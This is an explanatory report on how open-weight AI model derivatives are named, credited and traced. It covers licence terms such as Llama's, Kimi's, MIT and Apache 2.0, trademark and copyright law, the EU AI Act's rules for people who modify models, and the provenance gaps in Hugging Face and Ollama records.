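Like the volunteer's four-bit copy of Heron-8B, Debian's security fixes were meant to keep a product working as its developer intended. If every compressed copy had to drop the Heron name, people with ordinary laptops would have trouble finding Heron. A renaming rule for models therefore needs an exception for faithful conversions. Approving these would be harder than approving patches, because Mozilla's engineers could read Debian's patches to see what each one did, but nobody can read a change to eight billion weights that way. A developer who wanted to approve conversions would have to test each one.

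### Kimi's display rule and the Composer 2 case

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, asks for credit on the product instead of in the model's name. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a *Modified MIT License*, which adds one condition to the permissive MIT licence. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence for the next version, K2.5, has the same condition with the new name.

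On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. It presented the model as its own and named no outside base model. Users soon found references to Kimi. In Cursor's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, one quoted the display rule and asked why the company had not followed it. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss".

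In a statement on 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a hosting firm, Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor was well above the revenue threshold. In November 2025 it had announced that its annualised sales had passed $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. Under the public licence alone, it would have had to display the name. But Moonshot could have agreed different terms under the partnership, and its statement did not mention the display rule, so the case is not a proven breach of the licence.

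The model's origin was still concealed. Moonshot could excuse Cursor from giving credit because the credit was owed to Moonshot, and a licensor can choose not to enforce a duty that exists only in its licence. Nobody consulted Cursor's customers, who also had an interest in knowing what they were using, for example if their employers had rules about models from particular countries.

Even if Cursor had followed the display rule, the credit could have misled customers. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model, so Cursor's own training took about three times as much as Moonshot's. That is many times the one-third at which EU guidance treats a modifier as a provider. Displaying only "Kimi K2.5" would have met the rule but suggested that customers were talking to Moonshot's model, while "Composer 2, based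 on Kimi K2.5" would have been both compliant and accurate.

Moonshot AI released the weights of *Kimi-K3* in July 2026 under a new licence. It keeps the display rule and its thresholds, but the words to display are now "Kimi K3". It also requires companies that sell access to language models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if they and their affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Willison notes that Moonshot no longer describes the licence as a modified MIT licence, and that it calls the model "open weight", not "open source".

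The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that a start-up making $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, stays below the limit, while a giant cloud company is over it as soon as it has one Kimi customer. Moonshot also waives both requirements for anyone who gets the model through its "certified inference partners". If Cursor built a successor to Composer on K3 through such a partner, it would not have to display anything.

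TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) announces a newer model, from November, without mentioning licence terms.

### What permissive licences leave out

Standard permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with a work if they keep certain notices, are more common than custom ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found them on 61.4% of the 500 models it examined. Of those 307 models, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT.

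The MIT licence's only condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. It has no rule on names, changes or trademarks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is under this licence, according to Huxiu. A hobbyist could fine-tune it on anything, upload the result as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" and still comply with the licence if both stayed in place. Any objection would have to be based on another branch of law, such as trademark.

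Apache 2.0 comes closer to protecting a model's identity. People who distribute a changed version must put prominent notices on the files they changed, keep the existing notices and pass on the licence. The licence gives them no right to use the developer's trademarks, except in the ordinary way to describe where the work came from. The name "Osprey, based on Heron-8B" is plainly allowed. The licence doesn't require a new name, but it gives no permission to call a fine-tuned model just "Heron-8B".

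The Apache notice has two weaknesses for models. It has to state that a file was changed, but not how, so "modified by the uploader" could describe both a compressed copy and a copy with its refusals removed. It is also required only when someone distributes files, so a company that runs an altered Heron on its own servers and sells the answers doesn't have to give its customers a notice. Meta's badge rule is broader in this respect because it also covers products and services.

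Several leading developers now release models under Apache 2.0. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral-7B-v0.3 both use it. Google released Gemma 2 under its own terms, which list prohibited uses (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026), but released Gemma 4 31B under Apache 2.0 (*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, 2026). Alibaba licenses Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, but companies above a revenue threshold need an agreement to use its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max.

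The table compares the conditions for sharing a changed version. The last row, for fonts, shows what a renaming rule looks like.

| Licence | Name of the changed version | Credit | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No rule | Licence and notice file | None |
| Llama 3 | Must begin with "Llama 3" | Licence, notice file, "Built with Meta Llama 3" | None |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Must begin with "Llama", even if trained only on Llama's outputs | Licence, notice file, "Built with Llama" (no badge if trained only on outputs) | None |
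| Kimi K2.5 | No rule | Licence text; very large products display "Kimi K2.5" | None |
| Kimi K3 | No rule | Licence text; very large products display "Kimi K3", unless a certified partner supplies the model | None |
| MIT (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | No rule | Copyright notice and licence text | None |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8-27B, Mistral-7B-v0.3) | No rule, but no right to the developer's trademarks beyond describing origin | Licence text and existing notices | Each changed file must be marked as changed |
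| SIL Open Font License (fonts) | Must not use a reserved name | Copyright notice and licence text | None |

None of the model licences in the table requires a description of what changed. BigCode, a research project that released the code-writing model StarCoder, wrote a licence that comes closer. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares a modified version must keep the original model card and supply a similar or better one for the new version. Under that licence, it would not have been enough for the hobbyist to copy the old card.

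### How often the terms survive

A naming rule can only work if the next person in the chain sees it. Researchers have traced licence labels and notices through large numbers of models, but these audits did not measure how many derivatives use the name their licence requires.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traced licences through Hugging Face's model family trees and found that they tend to become looser with each generation, from Gemma and Llama licences near the top to permissive ones further down. Most of the uploaders who loosened the terms had no right to do so. Once one of them has labelled a Llama derivative "Apache 2.0", anyone who builds on it has no reason to suspect that their own model's name must begin with "Llama".

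More terms disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Licences written for machine learning, such as Llama's, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 did not keep StarCoder's licence type.

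These figures overstate the number of breaches. Many applications contain no weights and download the model by name when they run, and programmers may put any licence on their own code. The model's own terms still apply to the model. However, the figures do show that someone who reads only the application's licence will rarely learn that the model has conditions attached.

Compliance is also poor for permissive licences, which require little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. Only 132 of them, or 3.2%, included both the licence text and a copyright notice. Large organisations did no better, with both present in only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face. The original developer has therefore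 often supplied no notice for anyone to preserve. Where a model did have both, the copyright notice reached the application using it in 121 of 2,104 cases.

The researchers suggest that the hub's design explains much of this. On GitHub, where programmers usually add a licence file, 74.2% of the applications in the same study had both elements. On Hugging Face, uploaders typically pick a licence from a list for the model card and never add its text. The study could follow only chains whose makers had declared their training data, which is done for very few models, so the rates may differ in other chains.

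In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report licence conflicts in 52% of the supply chains they studied. Their broad definition of a conflict includes missing licences and MIT-licensed software that uses an Apache-licensed model, a common pairing that causes little trouble if each part keeps its own terms. The response from developers is more informative, since they had confirmed only 11 of the 60 conflicts reported to them, and fixed eight, by the time of writing. Half of the licence discussions the researchers found on Hugging Face model pages were still unresolved after two years.

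### A clause with all three duties

Meta's rule secures credit but spreads the name, while a renaming rule protects the name but would allow Osprey to hide its descent from Heron. Under Apache 2.0, people learn that something changed but not what. A developer could combine the useful parts. For Heron-8B, the clause might read:

1. Give any changed version its own name. Use "Heron" only to state descent, as in "based on Heron-8B".
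2. Wherever you offer the changed version, as a download or as a service, identify the exact Heron release that you started from.
3. In the same place, describe what you changed and how, and state whether you meant to change the model's refusals or values. List the safety tests that you ran on the changed version. If you ran none, say so.
4. If you changed only the format or precision, you may keep the name of the file that you converted. Add the format or precision to that name and identify the file.
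5. Pass these terms on to anyone who receives the model from you.

The hobbyist would have to publish the medical version under a name such as "ForumMed-8B", credit Heron and describe the forum posts. If they did not know whether the model had become less cautious, the clause would not require them to test it, only to say that they had not. The clinic could not learn even that from the copied card. The volunteer who compressed that version would have to call the result "ForumMed-8B-Q4", because point 4 refers to the file they converted and not to the original model.

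Someone who removes Heron's refusals could still publish the result, but only under another name and with a plain statement. A company that trained its own model only on Heron's answers would have no such obligations, since its model is not a changed version of Heron. Heron's developer would get less credit than Meta requires, but the name would never appear on an unrelated model.

Composer 2 would meet the naming requirement, since Cursor chose its own name, but not the credit requirement. The original model's developer could still waive the credit requirement in a private agreement, as Moonshot may have done. To protect users as well, the developer would have to publicly commit to granting no such waivers. Osprey would also fail only the credit requirement, but Heron's developer would first have to discover the connection between the two models.

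Point 4 is the weakest part. The volunteer can change only the model's precision and still alter some of its refusals, yet the clause lets the converted model keep the original name. The developer could require conversions to pass a test first, but that would need something like Mozilla's approval process. A custom clause also drives away some users, because companies' lawyers already know MIT and Apache 2.0 and would have to study anything new.

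PoisonGPT would fail the first point, because its makers uploaded an altered GPT-J under a near-copy of EleutherAI's name. But people who set out to deceive are the least likely to obey a licence, and whether a developer could enforce one against them is a separate legal question. The thieves who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter took its name and model card, but their program ran a dummy model. They may not have needed a licence for the weights, and a condition on changing the weights would not have applied.

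## Can trademark, contract or AI law stop a misattributed derivative?

Trademark law can probably stop a company from selling an altered model under the original's name, if the developer can find the company and is willing to sue. It is much less useful against a company that hides where its model came from. Licence conditions are legally weaker than many developers assume, because copyright may not protect weights. The EU AI Act's rules for people who modify models cover almost nobody who fine-tunes one.

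### What a trademark owner must show

A trademark is a sign, usually a name or logo, by which buyers recognise the business behind a product. In the United States, an owner must prove that it has a valid mark, that someone else used it in commerce without permission, and that the use is likely to confuse buyers. Registration helps but isn't essential, because section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also protects unregistered names. The section covers confusion about who made a product and whether the owner sponsored or approved it. For example, a user who knows that a stranger compressed Heron-8B may still assume that Heron's developer approved the result.

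Judges look at how similar the names and products are, how distinctive the mark is, how carefully people buy such products and whether anyone was actually confused. Bad intent counts against a defendant, but the trademark owner doesn't have to prove it, so a hobbyist who copies a name without thinking can still infringe.

Some model names are weak trademarks because they describe what the model does. "Privacy Filter" is one example, and OpenAI would find it easier to act against fakes that use the name "OpenAI". In 2024 the US trademark office refused to register "GPT" for OpenAI because it considered the term descriptive. "Heron", by contrast, is distinctive because it has nothing to do with language models. Releasing a model for free is less of an obstacle to trademark rights. In *Planetary Motion v. Techsplosion* (2001), a federal appeals court recognised trademark rights in the name of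 a program that its author had distributed online for free.

A developer can also weaken its own mark. US courts may treat a mark as abandoned if its owner lets others use it without controlling the quality of what they offer under it. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that the Freecycle Network, which helps people give away unwanted goods, had lost its marks this way. Anyone Meta sued over the name "Llama" could try the same argument, because Meta requires derivatives to include that name in their own.

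An EU trade mark exists only once it is registered. The owner can then act against anyone who uses the same name for the same kind of product, without having to prove confusion. If the name or product is only similar, the owner must show that confusion is likely. Well-known marks have extra protection against uses that exploit or damage their reputation. But EU law covers only use "in the course of trade", so it may not reach a hobbyist with no commercial purpose, though it does reach a company that sells access to the hobbyist's model.

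### One altered model, three labels

Suppose a company removes Heron-8B's refusals and sells access to the result.

If the company calls its derivative "Heron-8B", Heron's developer has a strong case in both jurisdictions. The company could reply that the name is accurate because the weights descend from Heron's, but that defence failed in *Champion Spark Plug v. Sanders* (1947). The US Supreme Court let a dealer sell reconditioned spark plugs under the maker's name only if the dealer clearly marked them as repaired or used. The Court added that some repairs could change a product so much that the old name would be wrong even with such a label. Removing Heron's refusals may well be that large a change for a clinic that chose Heron because it was cautious.

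"Heron-8B-uncensored" is harder to judge. The name shows that the model was changed, but developers also release their own variants with suffixes such as "Instruct" or "Coder", so a buyer could mistake this for an official one. US courts allow people to use a mark to refer to its owner's product (nominative fair use). *New Kids on the Block v. News America* (1992) set three conditions: the product must be hard to identify without the mark, the user must take no more of the mark than necessary, and the user must do nothing to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses the use. The company can meet the first two by using the word "Heron" without the logo. It may fail the third because "Heron" is the first word of its own product's name.

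Context can reduce confusion about who is behind a product. In *Toyota v. Tabari* (2010), the court that devised this test threw out an order barring two car brokers from using "Lexus" in web addresses such as "buy-a-lexus.com". The brokers did sell Lexus cars, and the judges thought few shoppers would take such an address for Toyota's own. On a hub page, a stranger's account name before the model's name and a first line disclaiming any connection with Heron's developer would have a similar effect, but both are lost when someone copies only the file.

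The third label, "based on Heron-8B", is lawful almost everywhere if it is true. In the United States it counts as nominative use, and EU law expressly lets people use a mark to refer to the owner's goods if they follow honest commercial practice. The company should still give the model its own name and keep the reference modest. If it advertised "based on Heron-8B, with Heron's medical safeguards", the mention of safeguards would be a false claim about quality, even though the model is based on Heron-8B. A separate defence, descriptive fair use, covers words used in their ordinary sense, so the maker of a bird-identification model may write that it recognises herons.

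The answers in this section are inferred from disputes over other products. The name disputes that AI companies are known to have won were about who owned a name, not about altered weights. In 2024, in a case between OpenAI and a company called Open Artificial Intelligence, a federal judge in California provisionally barred the latter from using "Open AI", with a space. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek became famous, China's trademark office announced that it had rejected 63 applications by other people to register the company's name or logo.

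### Concealed origin after Dastar

Osprey, the renamed Heron whose makers present it as their own work, doesn't use Heron's name, so Heron's developer would have to argue that the makers had stated a false origin for their product. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003) makes that argument very difficult.

Fox had let the copyright expire on a 1949 television series about the Second World War. Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut it to slightly more than half its length, gave it new titles and sold it for $25 a set as its own production. Fox and its partners sued for reverse passing off, and the lower courts awarded them twice Dastar's profits. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the "origin" of goods under section 43(a) is the producer of the physical product on sale, not the author of its content. Dastar had made the tapes it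 sold, so it was their origin.

Justice Scalia's opinion gave two main reasons. Once a copyright expires, the public may copy the work without credit, and a trademark claim for missing credit would bring back part of the expired right. A duty to name every contributor would also have no clear limit. For a video of the film *Carmen Jones*, a seller might have to credit the studio, the writer of the musical, the composer of the opera and the author of the original novel. The same problem arises with models, since a merged model can have four parents, each fine-tuned partly on text from other models.

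Osprey's makers copied a file and run it on their own machines, so under this reading they are the producers of what they sell. The Court noted that Fox would have won if Dastar had bought videotapes from Fox's partner and put its own label on them. The nearest AI equivalent is probably a company that forwards each request to Heron's paid service and sells the answers as Osprey's, rather than one that copies open weights.

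The opinion leaves open one other claim under Section 43(a), which also forbids advertising that misrepresents a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities". A slogan such as "trained from scratch by our own researchers" might break that rule, but silence about Osprey's parent would not. Only a business whose commercial interests have suffered can sue under Section 43(a), so Osprey's customers would have to rely on their contracts or on consumer protection law. EU consumer law treats misleading information about a product's commercial origin as an unfair practice if it would affect a purchase, but it protects individuals, not businesses such as the clinic.

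The law is thus much harder on passing off than on concealed origin, which mostly suits identity integrity. But the Court recognized that a seller who credits the original creator could face a claim for implying the creator's approval, so a cautious fine-tuner might conclude that it is safest never to mention Heron.

### Licence conditions and the doubt about copyright

A developer who wants credit or a clear statement of changes has to require it in the licence. The best precedent is a dispute over free software for programming the chips in model locomotives. Robert Jacobsen, who led the group that wrote it, accused a commercial rival, Matthew Katzer, of using some of the group's files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any description of the changes. The group's licence let people modify and distribute the files "provided that" they marked each changed file and did at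 least one of four other things, one of which was to rename any changed program and document how it differed from the standard version.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that someone who ignores a condition of a copyright licence has no permission to use the work and so infringes the copyright. The trial judge had thought that Katzer had at most broken a contract. An owner who licenses a copyrighted work usually gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement and can sue only for breach of the licence's promises, but the Federal Circuit read "provided that" in this licence as creating a condition. The distinction mattered because the software was free. Both sides admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages for breach of contract, whereas under copyright law a court can issue an injunction ordering the infringer to stop.

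The appeal court sent the case back without deciding whether Jacobsen should get his injunction. The trial court later ruled for him on the stripped authorship notices as well, under a separate US law against removing copyright information, according to Goodwin's *Jacobsen v. Katzer Open Source Licensor Prevails on Summary Judgment Motions* (2010). The parties settled before trial.

A clause that requires any derivative of Heron to carry a new name and a list of changes closely resembles the one Jacobsen enforced. But no one disputed Jacobsen's copyright in the code. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that model weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, and although Heron's developers chose the data and the training method, an automatic process set its eight billion weights.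 Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright's protection of compiled software is no reason to protect weights. Both are long strings of numbers that nobody can read, but compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote. They also find the case for protecting weights as a compilation of the training data weak, because developers mostly collect and filter that data automatically and don't own it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* is more open to human authorship, since control over the training process might be enough, but it treats the functional nature of weights as the harder obstacle. The EU, unlike the United States, also has a special right for databases, but it fits weights poorly because it rewards investment in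 gathering existing data, not in creating new data.

If there is no copyright in Heron's weights, nobody needs permission to copy or change them, so a condition on that permission has no effect. Some people already draw that conclusion, and Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) argue against it in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*. Relying on that conclusion is risky for a large company, because a court might find that copyright does protect the weights.

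Some parts of a release have firmer protection. The code that runs a model is probably copyrightable, although users can easily switch to other code. A model card written by people is ordinary text, so whoever copied OpenAI's card for the fake Privacy Filter probably infringed copyright unless OpenAI's licence allowed the copying. The legal website Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 in March 2026 after deleting the MIT licence file. If so, Rakuten failed to meet the licence's only condition, but DeepSeek's legal recourse would depend on whether Rakuten had copied something that copyright covers.

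### What contract can still reach

A licence may also be a contract, which doesn't depend on copyright but binds only those who agreed to it. The hobbyist who clicked "accept" on the page for Heron-8B may have promised to rename any derivative, but the volunteer who compressed the hobbyist's upload made no promise to Heron's developer, and neither did the company that put the volunteer's file on its servers. Henderson and Lemley point out that this is a particular problem for open-weight models, because their licences are meant to let people pass the weights on.

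US copyright law can also override the contract, because federal copyright law blocks state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. Federal courts disagree on which contract claims this covers. In 2022 one appeals court refused to let the website Genius enforce its terms against Google over copied text that Genius did not own. Another has generally upheld such contracts since the 1990s. Henderson and Lemley consider naming rules for derivatives to be at risk because these rules directly restrict copying and modification. They think terms against harmful uses, such as impersonation, are more likely to survive. On that reasoning, a naming clause written to prevent deception should be safer than one like Meta's, which promotes a brand.

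Developers have done little to test any of this. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under its model terms. Meta did send takedown requests in 2023 over unofficial copies of the first Llama, but gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests.

### What the EU AI Act asks of people who modify models

The AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Supplying a model for free counts if it is part of a commercial activity. If Heron's developer uploads Heron-8B to a hub, the developer is the provider, not the hub. The definition is a poor fit for passing off, because an impostor puts someone else's name on the model.

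In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Its indicative threshold for such a change is one third of the compute used to train the original. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text. A fine-tuned Heron has as many weights as the original, so the comparison depends only on the amount of text. If the developer trained Heron on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), someone else would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of forum posts would use about two millionths of that amount.

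For people who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the European Commission substitutes fixed numbers, which are a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the threshold.

Removing a model's refusals takes far too little compute to meet the Commission's threshold, and even improving its capabilities can take little. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving finished models. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The Commission's underlying principle is broader than its threshold, so the Commission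 could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals changes the model's systemic risk. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

Someone who crosses the threshold must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data they added. If the original model had systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier safety duties. Cursor's Composer 2 would be well over the threshold. But the documentation goes to the EU's AI Office on request and to businesses that build on the model, so Cursor could meet that duty without telling ordinary users about Kimi. Publishers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk.

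The rules for finished products are more useful to the clinic. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk AI system already on the market takes over the provider's duties, though a contract can divide the work differently. A company also takes on those duties if it substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and many medical devices come under a separate high-risk category. The maker of a triage assistant in either category would have to test the product and manage its risks whatever the model inside is called, which gives the maker a good reason to find out whether that model is really Heron.

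That protection has not started. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties. The table combines the new dates from *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, with the European Commission's dates for general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
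| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaking those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

### Suing real uploaders

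Heron's developer may have a strong trademark claim against an account called "user48213" but no way to enforce it. In the United States, it can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to order the hub to identify the account's owner, but the hub may have only a throwaway email address. If the uploader lives abroad, the developer may need a registered mark and a lawyer there, because *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) limited US trademark claims to uses of a mark in US commerce. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers who supply the EU market and requires them to appoint a representative there, but someone who uploads models under stolen names for fun is unlikely to do so.

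Copies are an even bigger obstacle. An injunction binds the defendant and those who work with the defendant, but not a volunteer who independently compressed the file or the many people who copied the volunteer's version. The developer would have to pursue each of them, so it would usually start with a complaint to the hub. Lawsuits make most sense against companies that sell access to a falsely named model, because those companies can be found, can pay damages, and produce the labels that reach clinics.

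Legal threats are more likely to stop honest people than impostors, because honest people are easier to find and more likely to comply. A developer could threaten everyone who writes "Heron" on a derivative, including those who legitimately write "based on Heron-8B". Most hobbyists would remove the name rather than pay for a legal defence, and users would lose the only public record of where those models came from. Legal threats can also discourage safety research. Henderson and Lemley describe how, while researchers were testing whether image models reproduced protected works, the image company Midjourney warned in its terms that it would pursue users who knowingly infringed other people's rights. Midjourney removed the warning after researchers objected.

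A developer can reduce this risk by publishing a trademark policy with the weights, promising never to object to a truthful "based on Heron-8B" statement. A fine-tuner could then credit Heron without hiring a lawyer.

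## Do model cards and hub records show where a model came from?

A model hub can usually show where a model came from only if the uploader filled in the record, and many uploaders leave the relevant fields blank. Most of what they do enter goes unchecked. Even a good record tends to lose detail as other people copy, compress and rename the model.

### What uploaders can record

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that would accompany each trained model and describe its performance, intended uses, limitations and ethical problems. Model cards suit developers who trained and tested the model themselves, but they work less well when a series of strangers modify a model in turn, because each has to describe a model they only partly know.

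On Hugging Face, a model card is the repository's README file, which begins with a block of structured fields. According to Hugging Face, uploaders can use these fields to name the parent model, training datasets, licence and any newer version, and to report test results. They can list several parents for a merged model. The hub infers a derivative's category, such as "merge" or "finetune", but uploaders can override it. Visitors can search for every model that names Heron-8B as its parent.

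These categories describe how someone made a derivative, not how it behaves. A Heron model fine-tuned to write Welsh and one fine-tuned to stop refusing requests both count as fine-tunes.

The parent field also leaves out the version, giving only an account name and a model name, such as "heron-lab/Heron-8B". A repository keeps its entire revision history, according to Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), so the parent file may still be there. But readers can't tell which revision the fine-tuner started from. And if a stranger took over the developer's abandoned account, as Saraf and Balassiano showed was possible, the link would lead to the stranger's model.

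Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends filling in as many sections of the card as possible, but says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

### How much is missing

Jewitt and colleagues collected the records of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. Only 29.6% of the records listed a base model, and 7.1% listed a training dataset. A model trained from scratch has no base model to list, and nobody knows how many of the 70% without one listed are derivatives, so the first figure doesn't show what share of derivatives list their base model. The dataset figure is easier to interpret because every useful model learned from some data.

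Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of derivation were empty. They trained classifiers to guess the missing entries from a model's tags and its configuration file, which software needs to load the model. Derivatives often lose general settings from this file, such as "temperature", and gain settings for a particular task or for compression. The classifiers use only the names of the settings, not their values.

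Filling the gaps raised the number of family chains whose methods could be traced from 31,795 to 131,788, so about three quarters of the larger total had been hidden. The guesses only cover how people made a derivative from a parent already on record, so they can't be used to identify a parent that nobody named. A guessed licence is only a prediction of what the uploader would have chosen, and doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

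Configuration files sometimes hold a more direct clue. The file for a model called "rockchatbot" includes the name of its parent, "microsoft/DialoGPT-small". A hub could read such entries automatically and ask the uploader to confirm them. But the entries are plain text that anyone can edit before uploading.

### What people check

In spring 2026 much the same team surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face (producers) and 95 who build such models into software (consumers). *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model's ancestry past its immediate parent. The table shows how respondents checked which base model they were working with; they could choose more than one answer.

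| Method | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Hub metadata, such as tags and cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

The true rates of checking are probably lower. About 7% of the 697 invited producers and 5% of the 1,838 invited consumers replied, and people who answer a 15-minute survey about documentation probably care about it more than most.

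Consumers worried less than producers about a model's origin. A quarter of consumers called disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model, compared with almost half of producers, and only 6.3% of consumers put hidden parent models among their three main worries. They worried more about models that perform worse than advertised. The two concerns overlap, since a mislabeled model may perform worse than its card says it does.

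The researchers also found that producers and consumers look for information in different places. 65.0% of producers put test results in the README, while the largest group of consumers expected them in the model card. On Hugging Face these are the same file, so some of the disagreement is only over terms. But producers most often put the model's name in the repository's name alone, where the next person can easily change it. One consumer wanted standard names because "everyone sees the name and remembers it to an extent", while other information gets lost.

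### How the DeepSeek-R1 label lost its details

The name "DeepSeek-R1" is an example of how this happens without any intent to deceive. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights, along with six much smaller models it had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. In May 2025 it updated R1 and added a new small model, "DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B". None of the small models was built from R1's weights, and their full names identify Qwen or Llama as the parent.

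Some people who compressed these models kept the full name. Willison ran a copy from the company Unsloth AI called "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-GGUF", which adds only the format. Others were less careful. The card *DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3-8B GGUF* correctly lists the small Qwen-based model as its base, but its first line offers compressed versions of "the DeepSeek-R1 model". Another card, *DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B GGUF Models*, includes what looks like template text about a compression method tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The uploader discloses which model was tested, but someone skimming the card could easily take the results as evidence about the Qwen-based model.

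Ollama, a program and hub for running models on personal computers, shortened the name much further. It lists R1 and the small models together as "deepseek-r1" and tells them apart by a tag after a colon, such as "8b" for eight billion weights. A user who leaves out the tag gets the model tagged "latest", according to Ollama's code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

The short names also came to refer to different models. Until late May 2025, "deepseek-r1:8b" fetched the Llama-based model. A week later it fetched the Qwen3-based one, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*. A team that tested "deepseek-r1:8b" in mid-May and installed it on a new machine in June would have been running a model it had never tested. Willison recommended a more explicit tag, "deepseek-r1:8b-0528-qwen3-q8_0", and then corrected the post because the short tag pointed to a smaller file than the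 one he had downloaded.

A year later, in May 2026, the command "ollama run deepseek-r1" still fetched the Qwen3-based model, compressed to 5.2 gigabytes. Users had to add "671b" to get R1 itself, which is 404 gigabytes in Ollama's list of versions from March, nearly 78 times as large. Ollama does give the full names further down the page and shows the architecture as "qwen3". But at the top it describes DeepSeek-R1 as a family whose performance approaches that of leading models, and in the announcement lower down it makes that claim about the R1 update and the 8B model together.

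The notes on that page were also out of date. They traced an 8B model to Llama 3.1, although the page no longer listed a Llama-based 8B model, and they linked the Qwen-based models to Qwen 2.5 without mentioning Qwen3. A careful user who read to the end could therefore conclude that "8b" was a Llama model.

In 2026, Ollama user aleshribar3 offered a modified copy of the Qwen3-based model on the page *DeepSeek-R1 with Tool Calling and Thinking*. The uploader disclosed the change but described the model as one of "DeepSeek's first-generation reasoning models", the description Ollama had used to introduce the January 2025 models in *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16*.

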